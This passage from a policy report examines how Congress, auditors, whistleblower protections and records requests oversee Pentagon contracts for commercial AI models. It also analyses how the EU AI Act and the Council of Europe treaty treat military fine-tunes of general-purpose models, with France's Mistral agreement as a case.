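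Warner's open letters to the companies suggest that some members of the responsible committees had little basic information about the models. The senators asked each company which models it had supplied and on which networks. They also asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or for bulk surveillance of Americans. The senators belonged to the minority party, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own.

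They also asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use of its product, and whether its contract prevented it from doing so. A secrecy clause could make a company reluctant to report a problem its engineers had seen, even to members with security clearances.

Auditors can examine a program in more depth than a committee hearing can, if they choose the right subject. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records and question staff. In 2022 the inspector general found that the Army had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept Microsoft's augmented reality headset. The headset program had cost about $1.5 billion by the following year. An auditor could similarly ask what level of performance the Pentagon required of ChatGPT before officers relied on it. However, the inspector general works within the department, and the defense secretary can stop an audit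 on national security grounds, though he must explain the decision to Congress.

The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency headed by the Comptroller General, is more independent because it works for Congress. It can review how the Pentagon runs its programs, in addition to any rights it has under the audit clause in the 2025 agreements. Its auditors would need clearances and some knowledge of how AI models are trained to examine a government version of a model. Like the inspector general, they usually start their reviews after officials have made the important decisions.

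Whistleblowers could alert both offices. Section 4701 of title 10 bars defense contractors from punishing employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office about violations of law related to a contract, or about serious dangers to public safety. The section excludes work for intelligence agencies, but their contractors' employees have separate channels through inspectors general. A company might also argue that a prototype agreement isn't the kind of contract the section covers.

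The lack of rules about retraining makes these channels less useful. Suppose an engineer learns that her company fine-tuned a model on weapons reports and delivered it without repeating its safety tests. If no law or contract term required the tests, she would have no violation to report. She would have to show a substantial danger instead, which could be difficult because nobody had run the tests.

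Warner and his colleagues also asked whether cleared engineers had a way to warn company leaders who lacked clearances. Without one, a chief executive could truthfully tell Congress he knew of no misuse while an employee knew of several cases.

### What the records lawsuit produced

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask a federal agency for its records and can sue if the agency doesn't release them. The Intercept did this with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It asked the Pentagon for its final, signed contract documents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and eventually received more than 400 pages.

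The public learned through the lawsuit that all four companies agreed to forecast the risks of future models and that OpenAI's engineers could work inside combatant commands. The Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had explicitly described the extent of the collaboration.

The government redacted the parts that would be most useful for overseeing the models. It withheld the descriptions of later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out everything under "System Oversight" and the final wording on Mission Models. Both grounds can be legitimate, since an enemy could learn something from a list of a model's military tasks and a competitor could learn from OpenAI's technical methods. An entire section on oversight seems less likely to consist of such details, but outsiders can't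 judge without reading it. A judge can inspect redacted pages privately and order their release, though courts tend to defer to the military on secrecy.

The Pentagon may have released the most revealing passage, its request for "minimal refusal rates," by mistake. If OpenAI's account is right, the passage came from a draft, and The Intercept had excluded drafts from its records request. Had the Pentagon handled that request correctly, The Intercept would not have learned from it what the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to build. A request that excludes drafts can miss terms that one party wanted but failed to get, because final contracts record only what the parties agreed.

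The process was slower than the deals. The Intercept published its account in September 2026, more than a year after the first agreement and four months after the Pentagon announced the deals for classified networks.

Other records requests have had similar or worse results. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' civil liberties. Mealey's *Parties* (June 2025) reported that the parties in two lawsuits over the Defense Department's and the NSA's use of AI were still negotiating or exchanging documents. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that whole pages were blacked out in the response to a request about a generative AI test that had cost the Air Force Research Laboratory more than $100,000.

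Even a generous release of records would be a limited check on models. The law covers records an agency holds, so it generally wouldn't reach training logs that stayed with the developer. It also can't make the Pentagon run new tests. A requester may learn that a contract calls for a refined model, but not whether the refinement made the model more dangerous.

### Speed, secrecy and elected government

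Officials make three main arguments for the present arrangements. They say that delay is dangerous because rivals are adopting military AI quickly and with little regard for human oversight, and that much of the work has to be secret. Trump's memorandum also implies that voters already have a way to control how the military uses AI, since it describes accountability as running from "our democratic process" through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission.

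Speed is a serious argument against making the military wait for an outside agency's permission. If a new model is much better than the old one at finding flaws in enemy networks, a six-month review would delay a real advantage. But speed is a much weaker argument against reporting. The Pentagon can waive its autonomous weapons rules and tell Congress up to 30 days later, so the notice doesn't delay the weapon. Congress could require the same kind of notice for a newly trained model.

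The Pentagon has reason to hide targets, capabilities and weaknesses, but that doesn't explain why it wouldn't tell a reporter whether it had tested four commercial models before awarding the contracts. Shanahan, who spent years in military intelligence and AI, kept sensitive details to himself when he ran the Pentagon's AI center but discussed its testing openly: "I owe it to people to talk about this." The waiver notices work similarly. Each must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, but the Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

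The argument from elected government is the strongest of the three, and some critics accept part of it. Khlaaf told Biddle that she worries about private companies making decisions in warfare that the state should make. But the argument depends on elected officials outside the executive branch knowing enough to object, and Warner and his colleagues had to ask the suppliers which models the Pentagon was using.

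Congress shares the blame for this because it gave the Pentagon until 2028 to complete its first required assessments and excluded systems with fewer than 500 users. In its next defense act, it could require a classified notice to the armed services and intelligence committees whenever the military or an intelligence agency starts using a model with new weights. The notice could cover who trained the model, on what kind of data, and which tests they repeated afterward.

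## How European law treats military versions of commercial models

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military purposes, so a developer can supply a targeting program to a European army without reporting it under the act. But the exclusion refers to systems, and the act imposes separate duties on the general-purpose models inside them. A company that sells a model in Europe may therefore have to document a version it fine-tuned for an army. The European Commission's guidelines don't settle whether it must.

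### What the act excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems from the law "where and in so far" as their sale, deployment or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exclusion depends on the activity's purpose, not on who carries it out. It therefore applies to a private contractor that runs a surveillance program for an intelligence agency, but not to an army doing civilian work.

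Negotiators agreed on this wording in the final stage of talks, according to *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a post on Verfassungsblog. The text published by the Council of the EU gives two reasons for the exemption in Recital 24, an introductory passage that helps to interpret the act. The first is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the second is that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is convincing for weapons but does little to explain why an army's document search tool should be exempt.

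The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. It has held that road safety and the administration of justice don't qualify, and that a government can't escape EU law just by adopting a measure in the name of national security. The Verfassungsblog post argues that the exclusion conflicts with this case law and that a later ruling could narrow it. Such a ruling would probably affect intelligence work more than weapons, because the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw.

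The act covers companies that put systems or models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. American government versions are usually outside the act because they are not on that market. A model that runs only on a Pentagon network in Virginia is one example. A foreign system can also come under the act if its output is used in the Union, as it would be if officers in Virginia sent the model's target rankings to a US base in Germany. But Article 2(3) separately excludes output used in the Union exclusively for military purposes.

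### Systems with military and civilian uses

Recital 24 explains what happens when a system serves both kinds of purpose or moves from one to the other.

| Situation | Does the act apply? | Who must comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use, and nobody uses it for anything else | No | Nobody |
| Someone uses a military system for civilian purposes or policing, even temporarily | Yes, to the new use | The body using it, unless the system already complies |
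| A company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, but the military may still use it freely for military purposes | The provider |
| A military uses a civilian system, with or without changes | Not to the military use | The provider, for the civilian product only |

For example, French gendarmes are members of the armed forces who mostly do police work. If they borrowed an army system to find a burglary suspect, the act would apply, and they would have to check that the system complied before using it.

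The last row of the table matters most to commercial developers. Google could sell the same Gemini chatbot to hospitals and to a European army, and the act would not regulate what soldiers did with it. The army could even have Google remove the chatbot's filters. *Scope and objectives*, a summary on the European Commission's website, describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, so by that description this chatbot would not be exempt. But the exemption in the act itself also covers military use, and the act prevails over the summary.

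### Does the exclusion cover models?

Under the act, ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model inside it is a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems," while two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development work before release, cover "AI systems or AI models." Lawyers normally presume that such a difference is deliberate. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

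Recital 97 supports the same reading. It explains that the rules on models continue to apply when a model is part of a system, and that models "with systemic risk," the act's category for the most capable ones, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations."

The best opposing argument comes from the opening sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security from the act as a whole, including its rules on models. A French minister could argue that training a model for nuclear submarines falls within those powers. It would also be odd to exempt a missile's guidance system but require the developer to publish a summary of the data used to train the model inside it.

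The literal reading fits the text better. But if a model exists only for a European military, a court would probably find a way to exempt it, and could use the opening sentence to do so. That sentence wouldn't help the Pentagon, because it protects only the powers of EU member states.

### What a company owes for the model it sells

A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must document how it trained and tested the model and, on request, show the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

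The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Many of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 could therefore still be covered in Europe. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is capable enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law.

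A company that also supplies a military still has all these duties for its commercial model. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is far smaller, and its attorney general has no comparable power to test a model.

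### Does a military fine-tune inherit those duties?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, including versions fine-tuned after release. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), concludes that the original provider's own fine-tuning is "never a new model." The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

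Read literally, this means that if Anthropic sells a Claude model in Europe and fine-tunes it for an army, the military version still counts as the same model. Anthropic would have to include the fine-tuning in the documentation that the AI Office can request, and any new danger in its risk assessment. This reading would even cover Claude Gov, if Anthropic made it from a model on sale in Europe.

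The Commission probably didn't intend to go that far. These guidelines don't discuss military versions, and the earlier ones on banned practices discuss the military exclusion only for systems. Neither document is binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Anthropic could also argue that it never supplied Claude Gov in the Union, so the AI Office has no authority over what happens to that version on an American network.

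The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out measures that companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the act's duties. It can't settle this question either, because the act determines which models those duties cover.

The table applies the Commission's guidelines to different kinds of military version. The answers are interpretations based on the assumption that the exclusion does not cover models.

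| How the military version is made | Is it the same model as the commercial one? | What could the AI Office learn? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies an unchanged copy | Yes | How the developer made the model, but not necessarily that a military uses it |
| The developer retrains the model to refuse less, or trains it on military data | Yes | How the training and the risks changed |
| The military or a contractor fine-tunes it independently | No, but the modifier has duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute | Usually nothing |
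| The developer trains a new model from scratch | No | How the developer made it, if it supplies the model on the EU market |

Incident reporting raises the same problem. The AI Office expects developers to report serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights, and malfunctions that lead to serious harm. The case for reporting is strong if a spy steals a military version from an army server, because the thief also gets most of what the commercial model can do. It is weaker if the model misidentifies a target and civilians die, because the deaths result from a use that the act excludes. In both cases, as in California, the developer can report only what it learns about.

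Companies also have extra time to make some military versions comply with the act. The deadline for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, is August 2, 2027, and the Commission applies it to a model's whole lifecycle. A military version fine-tuned in 2026 from one of those older models would therefore have the same deadline.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

The French company Mistral AI sells general-purpose models commercially and now also supplies the French military. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a three-year framework agreement in December 2025. The agreement covers models, AI assistants and document tools, on the ministry's own servers or in a private cloud. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework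 agreement* (2026), the users include the armed forces, the ministry's departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

The agreement also provides for custom models. Marchandon reported that Mistral promised to run its products on French infrastructure and to fine-tune models for the work. AllMind AI's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, a short automated summary, says the models will be trained on defense data and the terms are undisclosed. Anthropic disclosed about as much when it announced its Pentagon award and also promised to fine-tune models on military data. The public doesn't know which models Mistral will start from or who will test the results.

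Less is known about the money than for the Pentagon agreements, which had a published ceiling. France does disclose some contract values. In the same month, Airbus (2025) announced a French contract worth up to €50 million for putting AI into weapons and information systems.

The ministry's own AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the Mistral agreement, so the overseer is part of the customer, as at the Pentagon. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* describes AMIAD's purpose as coordinating and accelerating the use of AI in the armed forces, which means the agency is also responsible for promoting the technology.

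The AI Act does not apply to French soldiers' military use of Mistral's tools. Its application to the affiliated bodies is less clear, because the Atomic Energy Commission works on civilian energy as well as nuclear weapons, and merchant ships use the hydrographic service's charts. If Mistral supplies one assistant for both the military and civilian work, Mistral has to make sure it complies with the act. The research exemption probably wouldn't help, because it covers only systems developed solely for scientific research.

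The law is harder still to apply to the fine-tuned models. Running them on French government servers doesn't keep them off the market, since the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. Mistral says it will do the fine-tuning, which suggests that each military version remains part of a Mistral model and belongs in Mistral's documentation. But the Commission adds in a footnote that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model, and the ministry presumably controls the weights on its own servers. If the ministry counts as the modifier, it will almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold and have no obligations to the AI Office.

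Even if Mistral had to document the fine-tuning, France could invoke its national security powers to stop Commission officials from reading how the company had used military files. The act requires the Commission to keep the information it receives confidential, but that might not reassure a defense ministry enough.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has its own treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the European Commission's proposal on the treaty (2025), national defense is entirely outside its scope, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute. National security activities are also exempt, on the understanding that they respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

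Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the treaty's national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that applies regardless of the type of entity involved. This criticism overlooks the clause's human rights condition, though a state invoking the exemption would be the first to judge whether it had met that condition. The clause is also broader than the AI Act's exclusion in that it covers "all activities within the lifecycle" of a system, which makes it much easier to argue that a company fine-tuning a model for an intelligence agency is exempt.

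### Purpose in Europe, contracts and definitions in the United States

The EU statute itself excludes military systems, based on their purpose. A ministry and its supplier can't extend that exclusion with a secrecy clause. In California, whether the law covers a military version depends on the terms of the Pentagon contract and on how the law's definitions of deployment and modification apply. The developer can also redact much of any report.

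The European rule is easier to predict than California's, but it isn't stricter. If a military is the only user of a system, the AI Act requires no report on that system, whereas California may still require a redacted one. The Act's treatment of the model inside the system is harder to predict, because it depends on a definition, as in California, and on who controls the weights. A developer that uses its own computers to fine-tune a model for the German army has more reason to expect questions from the AI Office than one whose engineers do the same work in the army's data center.
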